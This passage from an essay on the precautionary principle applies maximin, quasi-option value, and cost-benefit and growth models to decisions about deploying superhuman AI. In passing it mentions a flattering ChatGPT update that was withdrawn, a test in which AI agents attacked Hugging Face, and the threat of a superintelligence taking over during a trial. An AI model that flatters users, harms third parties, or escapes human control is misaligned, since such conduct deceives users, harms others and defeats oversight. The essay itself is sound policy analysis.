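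| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity |

Under the Rio version, a minister may not refuse to limit a chemical merely because scientists aren't yet certain that it does damage, but she may still refuse for other reasons, such as the limit costing more than it is worth. The Wingspread version calls for action against small harms as well as large ones and doesn't mention cost.

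How strict the Wingspread version is depends on what the proposer has to prove. SEHN wrote that those responsible for an activity must "vouch for its harmlessness", which nobody can do with certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls the demand for certainty a misconception and says proposers would have to show safety only up to some threshold. A stricter threshold can require far more evidence. To be 95% confident that a drug kills fewer than 1 patient in 1,000, a company needs to treat about 3,000 patients without a death, and for 1 in 100,000 it needs to treat about 300,000.

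Placing the burden of proof on companies also gives them a reason to look for dangers. If a product counts as safe until someone shows otherwise, its maker may prefer not to know. Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market because the distributor had to supply evidence that it was safe.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts weak versions like Rio's. He calls them truisms, though useful ones, because some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it was certain to be a problem. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

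For example, a new therapy for a disease that kills 1,000 people a year might prevent 400 of those deaths, or it might cause a fatal reaction and kill 400 more people a year. A government that follows the strong version of the principle has to ask whether each possible decision could do serious harm.

| Decision | How it could cause deaths |
|---|---|
| Approve the therapy | Up to 400 more patients a year die of the reaction |
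| Ban the therapy | Up to 400 patients a year die whom it would have saved |
| Allow only a small trial | Some volunteers die of the reaction, and other patients die waiting |

Nobody can show that any of these decisions is safe, so the strong version forbids all three. Sunstein gives the real example of the "drug lag", the time patients wait for a medicine while regulators require more tests. Precautions can also replace one danger with another. For example, a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal.

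In practice people don't feel paralysed, and Sunstein thinks this is because they see only some of the dangers. They mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size, and they tend to assume that nature is benign. Families usually know whom to blame when their child dies of a reaction to a drug, but they may never hear of a drug that would have saved their child. Governments also choose which dangers to be cautious about. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, but the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood.

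In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel defends precaution but finds most of its supporters' replies to this charge inadequate. One reply is to ignore dangers for which the evidence falls below a set level. This rules out wild guesses, but the principle still contradicts itself whenever the evidence that the precaution could cause harm also reaches that level.

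Another reply is to consider only the danger at hand. On this view, a surgeon who gives antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, even if the drugs help resistant bacteria evolve. Steel objects that people deciding whether surgeons should do this routinely have no good reason to ignore resistance.

A third group of supporters argues that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them, so poisoning a patient is worse than failing to cure one. But a government also acts when it bans a drug, and it imposes the ban on patients who may want to take the risk.

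The Wingspread statement partly answers Sunstein's objection. It requires people to examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action". Sunstein leaves out this sentence when he quotes the statement. But the statement includes no guidance on what to do if every alternative is dangerous.

### Maximin and its counterexamples

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, avoids paralysis because it compares the dangers. As many as 1,400 people a year could die if the government approves the therapy, while 1,000 will die if it bans the therapy, so maximin favours the ban. It would do so even if doctors were 99% sure that the therapy worked and put the chance of the fatal reaction at 1%, although approval would then save an expected 392 lives a year. It would also rule out the small trial, since volunteers might die.

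The economist John Harsanyi thought a rule like this was absurd. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagined someone in New York who can have a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. To take the better job she has to fly, and the plane might crash, so under maximin she should stay. Harsanyi added that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street or get married.

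He was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members. But Rawls had said that maximin was not a good guide to uncertain choices in general, and had listed special features of a situation that would make it reasonable. Stephen Gardiner adapted these in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). By the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, he would apply maximin only if

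- nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely insecure;
- the people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and
- the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

These conditions exclude Harsanyi's everyday cases. Airlines keep accident records, so the traveller can find out roughly how dangerous the flight is, and she cares a lot about the better job. Accident rates for crossing a street are also known, and people have places to go. People can't calculate the chance that their own marriage will fail, but most who marry care a lot about what they hope to gain. The conditions also exclude the therapy case, since 400 lives a year is not a small gain.

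Harsanyi also described a doctor with two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer. A rule of helping whoever is worse off would require her to give the drug to the cancer patient, who will die soon anyway. This is a strong objection to giving the worst-off absolute priority, but it doesn't affect Gardiner's principle, because the doctor knows what will happen and only has to decide whom to help.

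These conditions don't remove Harsanyi's deeper disagreement. He thought a rational person could always assign a probability to an outcome, even if it was only her best guess, and should then maximise expected value. On his view, Gardiner's condition about unknown probabilities is never a reason to use a different rule.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) avoids this dispute by basing precaution on aversion to risk rather than on missing probabilities. People can then give extra weight to the worst case without ignoring everything else. With two possible outcomes, one simple way to do this is to square the probability of the better one and give the remaining probability to the worse one. A 50% chance of disaster then counts as 75%, but a 1 in a million chance of a crash counts as about 2 in a million, so the traveller still goes to Chicago.

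### When cautious people disagree

More than one rule can count as cautious. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the chemical would certainly harm animals that drink there. Scientists disagree about whether the lake needs the treatment, will recover without it or will die regardless. Let the lake's death count as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

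| | Treatment would save the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because treatment could lead to a dead lake and sick animals, which is worse than a dead lake alone. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best that people could have achieved in the same circumstances. Doing nothing could leave them 7 points short of that best result, and treating the lake only 5, so this rule favours treatment. Hansson thinks maximin is the truly precautionary rule, while others prefer minimax regret because it counts lost benefits.

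Gardiner's conditions don't settle the matter, because they require an option with an acceptable worst outcome and the lake may die whatever people do. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues more generally that several ordinary practices in navigation, taken together, match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Suppose a precaution costs a million dollars and will certainly prevent a disaster that would cost a trillion. Anyone who thinks the disaster has more than a one-in-a-million chance of happening would pay for the precaution on expected value alone. Sunstein similarly objects that real environmental decisions usually involve hard trade-offs.

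The principle is still useful within these limits. A government may refuse to act because nobody can agree on the probability, and Gardiner gives it a reason to act without one. He also replaces a vague dispute about caution with four narrower questions about whether the conditions hold. He thinks people who argue about precaution and climate change are really disagreeing about these questions, such as which outcomes are unacceptable.

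### Steel's repair

Steel keeps the Rio Declaration's idea that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat, and adds a requirement of proportionality. Proportionality has two parts, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle can't justify a precaution if the same version also counts against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

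A regulator could apply this to the therapy. "Forbid anything that might kill patients" fails the consistency test, because the ban might kill patients too. She could try "forbid anything that controlled studies have linked to patients' deaths". If such studies show the fatal reaction, but the cure is only a guess from work on cells, this version counts against approval but not against a ban. She then has to consider the downsides of a ban. If a blood test can identify the patients who would react badly, requiring the test is better than banning the therapy.

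Steel's method therefore avoids Sunstein's objection when the evidence is stronger on one side. When controlled studies support both the reaction and the cure, the second version fails too, and the regulator has to look for another. Steel advises choosing a safety target first, and then the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. The regulator could set a target of minimizing total deaths, but that would be close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

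Consistency also stops people from using precaution to justify whatever they already want to do. Steel's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. A war launched to prevent a possible attack may itself be catastrophic, so a version of the principle that recommends the war may well also forbid it.

### Sunstein's own principles

In 2003, Sunstein offered no replacement for the precautionary principle beyond asking regulators to look at all the risks. He recommended balancing costs against benefits in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), and proposed two limited precautionary principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006).

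Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how likely or large an irreversible harm is should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for an option. Under his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst outcomes. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to grasp how much a small chance of an enormous loss matters, politicians put off measures with immediate costs and distant benefits, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities.

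Neither principle would decide the therapy case. Deaths are irreversible whether they result from approving the therapy or banning it, and a few hundred deaths a year are not a catastrophe in Sunstein's sense, so he would have regulators compare the expected benefits and harms. His principles are more useful when one choice could lead to a far worse outcome than the other. They are also closer to Gardiner's than his criticism suggests, since both men reserve special caution for terrible outcomes with unknown probabilities, though Sunstein is more willing to ask what would be lost by being cautious.

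### Dupuy's attack from the other side

Dupuy thinks the precautionary principle is too timid. He faults it for overlooking people's disbelief in disaster. He also objects to its references to "the current state of scientific and technical knowledge", which he takes to imply that more research could remove the uncertainty. He thinks the uncertainty about the gravest dangers is part of the situation itself, and gives three reasons.

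Ecosystems can absorb damage for a long time and then collapse suddenly, so people notice the danger too late. In technical systems, small early events can end up determining the outcome. And nobody can predict an event that depends on future knowledge, because predicting that knowledge would mean already having it.

Research can push back all of these limits except the last. Ecologists have found that some lakes recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a collapse, which can give some warning, though not a reliable one. In Arthur's model, small early events can make the winner unpredictable even though the odds are easy to calculate. But the point about future knowledge is sound, and it applies well to AI, because people who could work out everything a far more capable system would discover wouldn't need the system.

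Dupuy adds that people sometimes don't know what they don't know, and so can't tell whether to take precautions. The makers of CFCs were in this position before 1974. No rule that begins with a known threat could have helped them, though Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct might have.

Dupuy also thinks that calculating probabilities leaves out part of ethics. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, it is right to bet on black even if the ball drawn is white. But we judge a drunk driver more harshly if he kills a child than if the road happens to be empty. Dupuy believes that later generations will judge our technological choices by results that depend partly on luck. He may be right about blame, but the driver should have stayed off the road in either case and could have known that before setting out.

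Dupuy's criticism applies better to some uses of the principle than to its wording. The Rio version bars governments from postponing measures because of uncertainty, whether or not research could ever remove that uncertainty. But a government that responds to every warning by funding another study assumes, perhaps wrongly, that research will eventually settle the question.

### Gardiner's conditions and superhuman AI

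Suppose governments have to decide whether to let companies build superhuman AI in the next few years. The condition about probabilities seems to hold, because there are no past superintelligences from which to estimate the risk. People who agree with Irving about what remains unknown can still put the chance of extinction at 5% instead of his 50%. Harsanyi would tell both sides to act on their best guesses, but guesses that differ tenfold are surely "extremely insecure".

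The threat also has to be realistic. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging a threat's plausibility by factors such as how well it fits with what scientists know and whether it has precedents or good analogies. Loss of control over AI does fairly well by these standards. Researchers have described how it could happen, and the attack on Hugging Face is a partial precedent, though it was very far from a takeover. A threat can be credible without being likely. The prospect of a dictatorship lasting a million years is harder to assess, because it depends on several technologies that nobody has built.

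People disagree less about whether the worst outcomes are unacceptable. A few would be content for machines to replace humanity, but nearly everyone else would regard extinction or permanent tyranny as intolerable.

The serious dispute is over whether people have little to gain. Rawls, quoted in Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, describes a person who "cares very little, if anything" for what he might gain above the minimum. That description might fit the healthy person in Jonas's argument, but it doesn't fit anyone whose life depends on a cure. If superhuman AI could prevent a quarter of the world's 60 million deaths a year, delaying it for two years would result in 30 million preventable deaths.

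One defense of the condition is that some losses are so terrible that no gain can make up for them. According to the Encyclopedia, the economist Jonathan Aldred interprets it this way. People could then want the gains very much for their own sake and still care little about them compared with avoiding extinction. But on this reading, the size of the gains doesn't matter, and neither does how small the danger is, provided it is credible. The decision then depends entirely on where people draw the line between credible and fanciful threats, and anyone who counts too many threats as credible will have to give up almost every powerful technology.

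A more promising defence is that people could get most of the benefits another way. Companies might develop AI systems that are very good at designing drugs but can't run a business or write software. If such systems could provide 90% of the medical benefits, people would have much less to gain from building a general superintelligence soon. If they could provide only 10%, the condition would fail for anyone who cares about those lives. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and Amodei's hopes for biology depend on systems more capable than people in most fields, not only in drug design.

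The minimum also has to be guaranteed. A company that stops developing superhuman AI can't guarantee humanity's safety from it, because its rivals may carry on. If all the governments able to build it held off, they could come much closer to that guarantee, though wars and pandemics would still threaten people in the meantime.

Gardiner's condition is easier to meet for a short delay than for a permanent ban, although 30 million deaths would still be a large loss. A delay is also worth more if researchers can use it to make the technology safer. If they learn nothing, governments will face the same danger when the delay ends and have just as much to gain by going ahead.

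## What it is worth to keep a choice open

How much a delay is worth depends largely on what people learn during it. Economists worked out how to calculate this in the 1970s, while studying land use. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still flood it for a dam next year, but once it has flooded the valley, it can't bring it back if botanists later learn that a valuable plant grew there. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied choices of this kind in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Claude Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests.

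An ordinary cost-benefit comparison replaces each uncertain future value with its average. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that if a step is irreversible and people will learn more about its effects by waiting, this comparison favours the step too much. The result holds even for people who don't mind risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let companies deploy a new technology. Deploying it now would bring a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, it would bring a benefit of 100 with probability 0.9 or a loss of 500 with probability 0.1.

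| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 10 + (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 500) | 50 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 500) | 40 |
| Wait, learn which it is, then deploy only if it is safe | 0.9 × 100 | 90 |
| Deploy now, learn which it is, and withdraw if it is dangerous | 10 + (0.9 × 100) | 100 |

An official who forgets that researchers will learn something compares the first two rows and deploys, because waiting seems only to lose the first 10. If researchers will find out in time whether the technology is dangerous, she should compare 50 with 90 and wait.

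Quasi-option value is what people gain by not committing yet, because they may learn something before they choose. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calculate it as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, which here is 90 − 40 = 50. They describe it as a kind of tax that would correct the official's mistake. If she subtracted 50 from the value of deploying now, she would compare 0 with 40 and correctly choose to wait.

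The quasi-option value is different from the net advantage of waiting, which is 90 − 50 = 40. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper partly because another economist, Freeman, had confused the two. The quasi-option value is never negative in this kind of problem, but the net advantage can be. If deployment brought 60 in the first period instead of 10, deploying now would be worth 100 and waiting would still be worth 90. The government should then deploy, even though the quasi-option value would still be 50. Arrow and Fisher had made the same point in 1974, when they wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which people then weigh against the costs as usual.

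If companies can withdraw the technology, much as OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to ChatGPT, there is no reason to wait.

Maximising expected value gives the right answer if the calculation includes the later choice. The 90 in the table is itself an expected value. Fisher and Hanemann make the same point when they say that quasi-option value isn't a separate benefit to add to an analysis that already takes learning into account. Some writers nevertheless treat it as an argument against maximising expected value. *Metis AI* (Li 2026), a paper about computer tasks that resist automation, argues that standard expected-value methods commit to irreversible actions too early, which is true of a system that ignores later choices.

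### What a delay has to teach

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the research is not very good. Suppose that if the technology is dangerous, researchers have a probability *q* of finding out in time. Waiting is then worth 40 + 50*q*, which is more than 50 when *q* exceeds 0.2. Even a study that would miss the danger three times in four would justify the delay, because the possible loss is much larger than the 10 that people give up by waiting.

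Someone also has to act on the result. If researchers were certain to find the danger but there was an 80% chance that companies would deploy the technology anyway, waiting would be worth 50, the same as deploying now. A government that expects to lose control of the decision during the delay therefore gains much less from research.

Research also costs money. In the example, the government should pay up to 40 for a study that settles the question, because its best choice without the study is worth 50.

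Sometimes people can learn only by going ahead with a project. Fisher and Hanemann's example is oil under the sea off California, where a company may have to drill a few wells to find out how much there is. They thought such cases were unusual among environmental decisions. Biologists can search a forest's plants for medicines without cutting the forest down, and logging it teaches them nothing about those medicines.

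If people can learn about a technology's dangers only by using it, a small, reversible trial may be better than either waiting or full deployment. A trial at a tenth of full scale would bring 1 in the first period, and if it was sure to reveal any danger, it would be worth 1 + 90 = 91 in total. But small trials often miss things. With only a 10% chance of revealing the danger, this one would be worth 46, less than the 50 from deploying everywhere at once. Fisher and Hanemann conclude that the right amount of early development depends on how much information each additional amount produces. Anyone who recommends a pilot project should therefore be able to say what it could detect.

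### How fast AI should spread

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, apply this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They imagine an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that switched can't switch back. The more capable the technology is by then, the greater the damage.

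In one model, people learn about the risk of disaster as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In a numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The best plan in the model is to allow the technology in the least dangerous sectors first, expand its use slowly at the beginning, and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

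The old technology in the example improves by 2% a year. The last sector should adopt the new one after about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

A more promising technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, a disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable. Second, when benefits grow quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of the total.

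The result depends heavily on the discount rate, the rate at which the planner reduces the value of future gains and losses. At the 4% a year that Acemoglu and Lensman use, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year counts as about 71 times its present yearly size, while one that grows by 3.8% counts as 500 times. The result also reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the new technology produces, so that faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. The 40 and 60 years are therefore illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions.

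Firms left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because they would bear only part of the damage. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector's use of AI according to the expected damage that its firms ignore. A single rate for all sectors would slow adoption but couldn't stop a dangerous sector from adopting first. If regulators can't set separate rates, they can bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a fixed date and leave the others free to choose.

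Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls learning that needs no adoption "lab learning". In his own model, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely, with a 50% chance at half of full adoption. The next table applies this rule to the earlier example.

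| Deployment in the first period | Value if people can undo it | Value if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| 10% | 46 | 45.5 |
| 60% | 76 | 58 |
| 100% | 100 | 50 |

When people can undo deployment, they should deploy the technology everywhere at once, because that brings the most benefit and reveals any danger soonest. When they can't, they still learn more from wider deployment, but more of the economy is stuck with the technology if it turns out to be dangerous. The best compromise in this example is to deploy it in 60% of the economy.

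The possibility of learning therefore makes an optimist more careful, since the government would otherwise have deployed everywhere. That possibility can also give a pessimist a reason to begin. If the possible loss were 1,200 instead of 500, full irreversible deployment would be worth −20, so a government that expected to learn nothing should never deploy. A government that expected to learn should follow Gans's rule and deploy at slightly over half of the full scale, which is worth about 5. Gans finds the same pattern in his own model, where harmful AI also does damage in the first period, unless the planner is so pessimistic that no good news could change her mind.

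### Which kind of learning fits AI

Acemoglu and Lensman agree with Gans that irreversible adoption calls for some caution, and they say in their conclusion that early use in a few sectors might teach people how to use AI safely. They disagree with him about how much people can learn without such use. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that people can hardly assess before AI is on the market.

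Gans accepts that testing in advance works for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same inside and outside the laboratory. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. AI might discourage students at first, by making it harder to assess their work, and help them later as a personal tutor. A short experiment would probably pick up only the first effect.

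Acemoglu and Lensman also use schools as their example of a place where adoption may be irreversible. If they are right and Gans is right about how people learn, schools belong in the last column of the table. An education ministry should then introduce AI in some schools first and leave the others as they are. Comparing the two groups would probably teach it more than introducing AI everywhere, which would leave it with nothing to compare the results to.

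Gans wrote partly in response to a 2023 open letter whose signatories wanted AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He treats this as a proposal to delay adoption. But people could have kept using and learning from GPT-4 during the pause, so his argument applies only to what they would have learned from its successors. The signatories also wanted companies and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. Whether the pause would have been worthwhile depends partly on how much of that work they could have done in six months.

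Developers can learn about some dangers before they sell anything. The test that led to the attack on Hugging Face taught investigators a lot about groups of AI agents. But it also harmed another company, so learning in a laboratory isn't always as safe as Gans's name for it suggests.

The danger of losing control of a superintelligence may fit neither model. If Irving is right about the phase shift, people will learn little about this danger from testing weaker systems, so they have less to gain by waiting for the results. In Gans's model, people who discover harm can stop AI from spreading further, but they couldn't do so if the system took over during the trial. A smaller trial wouldn't help unless people could be confident of containing the system.

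### When prevention is irreversible too

Preventing harm can also commit people to something they can't undo. An electricity company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the resulting tension in climate policy. People who expect to learn more may want to emit less now in case the damage is permanent, but they may also want to spend less on controlling pollution in case the equipment proves unnecessary.

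Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example in which the choice between acting now and waiting is close. A government can end all emissions of a pollutant by spending an unrecoverable $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years people will know whether the figure from then on is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. The government would do better by $87 million if it waited ten years and acted only if the damage proved high, even though ordinary cost-benefit analysis puts the benefit of acting now at $2.5 billion, more than the cost. Waiting is better because the even chance of never having to spend the money slightly outweighs the harm from the extra pollution.

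That example assumes that 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1% does, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better than waiting by $162 million. Quasi-option value can therefore favour either acting now or waiting, depending on whether the harm or the cost of preventing it is harder to reverse.

Wider uncertainty makes waiting more attractive in Pindyck's example. If the damage per ton will turn out to be either zero or $40, waiting is better by $506 million, even though the bad outcome is now worse. He explains that the government will eventually act in the bad case anyway, so the value of waiting depends only on the good case, in which it would regret having spent the money.

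This reasoning is sound only if the government can still act effectively after ten years, and if the damage in the meantime stays limited. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people who wait sometimes can no longer take the action they had in mind. Whether advanced AI poses this problem is one of the main points in dispute. A government that waits ten years for proof that AI companies are dangerous may find that they have become too powerful to regulate.

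Other models lead to different conclusions about uncertainty. Saphores and Carr studied uncertainty about the environment itself and found that when it is large enough, people should cut emissions immediately. So knowing that a situation is uncertain isn't enough to decide what to do. In a later survey, *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2006) adds that pollution may do little harm up to some unknown threshold and enormous harm beyond it. He thinks this favours earlier and stronger action, but knows of no easy formula for how much earlier or stronger.

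The case for acting early is stronger when people can cancel the precaution. In Pindyck's first example, acting now would become the better choice if the government could recover more than about three quarters of the $2 billion by reversing the policy after ten years. A rule that AI companies must report dangerous test results is easy to repeal. A pause is also fairly easy to end, although nobody can recover the benefits lost while it lasted. A large inspection agency with its own buildings, staff and equipment is harder to dismantle, so a government should want better evidence before creating one.

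### Outcomes nobody has listed

To calculate a quasi-option value, people need a list of possible outcomes, a probability and a value for each, and some idea of what they might learn before they have to choose. If an important outcome is missing, the answer can be badly wrong. Suppose nobody in the first example had thought of the loss of 500. Deployment would seem to be worth 10 + 100 = 110 and waiting only 100, so the government would deploy at once and consider the decision easy.

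The makers of CFCs could have listed fire, poisoning and expense as dangers of a refrigerant, but not damage to the ozone layer. The method is least reliable with very new technologies, whose effects people know least about.

Adding a row for "something else" doesn't solve the problem, because people would have to invent a probability and a loss for it, and the result would depend almost entirely on those numbers. They also couldn't say what research would reduce the uncertainty, or how long it would take. In the example, a government can compare the cost of a study with its value of 40 only because it knows what the study is for.

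More information may not settle the question even when the list is complete. Li borrows a distinction from the organisational theorist Karl Weick between missing information and conflicting interpretations of the same information. Two officials might agree that AI will let most people live comfortably without work or influence. If one counts that as a benefit of 100 and the other as a loss of 500, another ten years of research might not bring them any closer to agreement.

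People who can't list the possible outcomes can still follow Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, or Sunstein's to give up something for flexibility. But without a list, they can't say how much to give up. A government might sensibly give up a month of a new product's benefits for flexibility alone, but it would need a more definite idea of the danger before it gave up ten years of them.

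## Weighing the cost of an unlikely catastrophe

When people can name a danger and roughly estimate its probability, government economists have a standard method for calculating how much to pay to reduce it. They use this method for road safety and air pollution. It applies to a small chance of mass death in the same way as to a small chance of a car crash, and it requires no assumptions about future generations.

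### The value of a statistical life

The method starts from what people will pay to be slightly safer, which economists infer largely from the extra wages workers want for dangerous jobs. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation has raised its figure from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million today because prices and incomes have risen.

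Now suppose a programme lowers every American's risk of dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. For 330 million people, that saves

330,000,000 × 0.001 = 330,000 expected lives,

which are worth 330,000 × $14.2 million, or about $4.7 trillion. At a rounder $10 million a life, which many economists still use, the total is $3.3 trillion. The programme passes the test if it costs less than that. Most likely it will save nobody, because the catastrophe wouldn't have happened anyway, but the same is true of most people's seat belts.

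The figure becomes less reliable as the danger grows. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid a tiny risk can't afford to pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death. Even the 0.1 points in the example come to $14,200 per American, including children, which many families couldn't afford. The $4.7 trillion is therefore probably somewhat more than people would give up.

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied this kind of reasoning to human extinction in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Some people feared that a particle collider on Long Island might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion and supposed, for the sake of argument, that the collider had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing it each year. The expected cost was $60 million a year, so the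 collider was worth running only if its scientific benefits exceeded its ordinary costs by more than that.

Posner's $600 trillion works out to less than $100,000 for each person alive at the time. At $14.2 million for each of today's 8 billion people, the expected cost would be about $11 billion a year, enough to justify closing almost any laboratory. But physicists had good reason to think the danger was much smaller, since cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, the expected cost falls to about $11 million a year. The calculation helps show which guess matters most, but not whether anyone should trust a probability that small.

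### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites Posner as a precedent but considers dangers that more people take seriously. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It uses Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI disaster, 3% for a disaster from an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is then about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

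On these figures, the programme in the example would remove a tenth of the danger. Governments could start with vaccines against the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment and safer laboratories. If a package of such measures cost the United States $400 billion, it would be worth buying even if it removed less than a hundredth of the danger.

Ord's estimates are personal judgements, and AI accounts for more than half of the total. But the $400 billion package would still be worth its cost if the true danger were only a tenth as big, because removing a tenth of that danger would be worth about $470 billion. If the danger were a hundredth as big, the package would cost more than it is worth.

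Shulman and Thornley also have political reasons for leaving future generations out of the argument. Suppose that extinction would prevent 1,000 generations as large as the present one, and that a government counted them all equally. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth more than 160 years of America's output. They say this kind of argument "overshoots" because acting on it would impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. They think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much as one that counted future generations equally. Governments could also pay for projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges for survivors, if voters were willing.

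This is a strong argument for precautions with small downsides. Vaccines and safer laboratories require little sacrifice, so people who disagree about the far future can agree to fund them. It is less clear that they could agree on precautions for AI, where the most effective one might be to give up large benefits for years.

### Faster growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied how large a risk those benefits would justify. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's consumption. This is less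 than the 10% gain, so people should keep using AI. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten times a year's consumption. If the chance of extinction is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and they should never begin.

When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, they should use AI for 40 years. They would then consume 55 times as much if they survived, but the chance of extinction would be 1 in 3. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

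Jones also considers AI that carries a one-time risk of extinction when people start to use it. The table gives the largest risk he finds worth taking.

| Each doubling of consumption adds | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
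| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Unlimited consumption adds little in the lower rows because wellbeing has a ceiling there. In the middle row, if a year of life today is worth 6, a year with unlimited consumption is worth only 7. A 1 in 7 chance of losing everything would cancel that gain. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half the gain anyway, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 in 14.

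The benefit of longer life has no such ceiling. If AI halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model would double to 200 years, and even people who gain little from more consumption would accept a risk of extinction above 25%. Jones writes that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". Whether to gamble on AI therefore depends much more on what it will do for medicine than on how rich it will make people.

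Economists usually assume that extra consumption loses value fairly fast as people get richer, which favours the lower rows. Jones points out that poor people, for whom doubling consumption again might pay for a doctor, could reasonably accept more danger than rich people. He also admits that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should want lower limits on risk than his.

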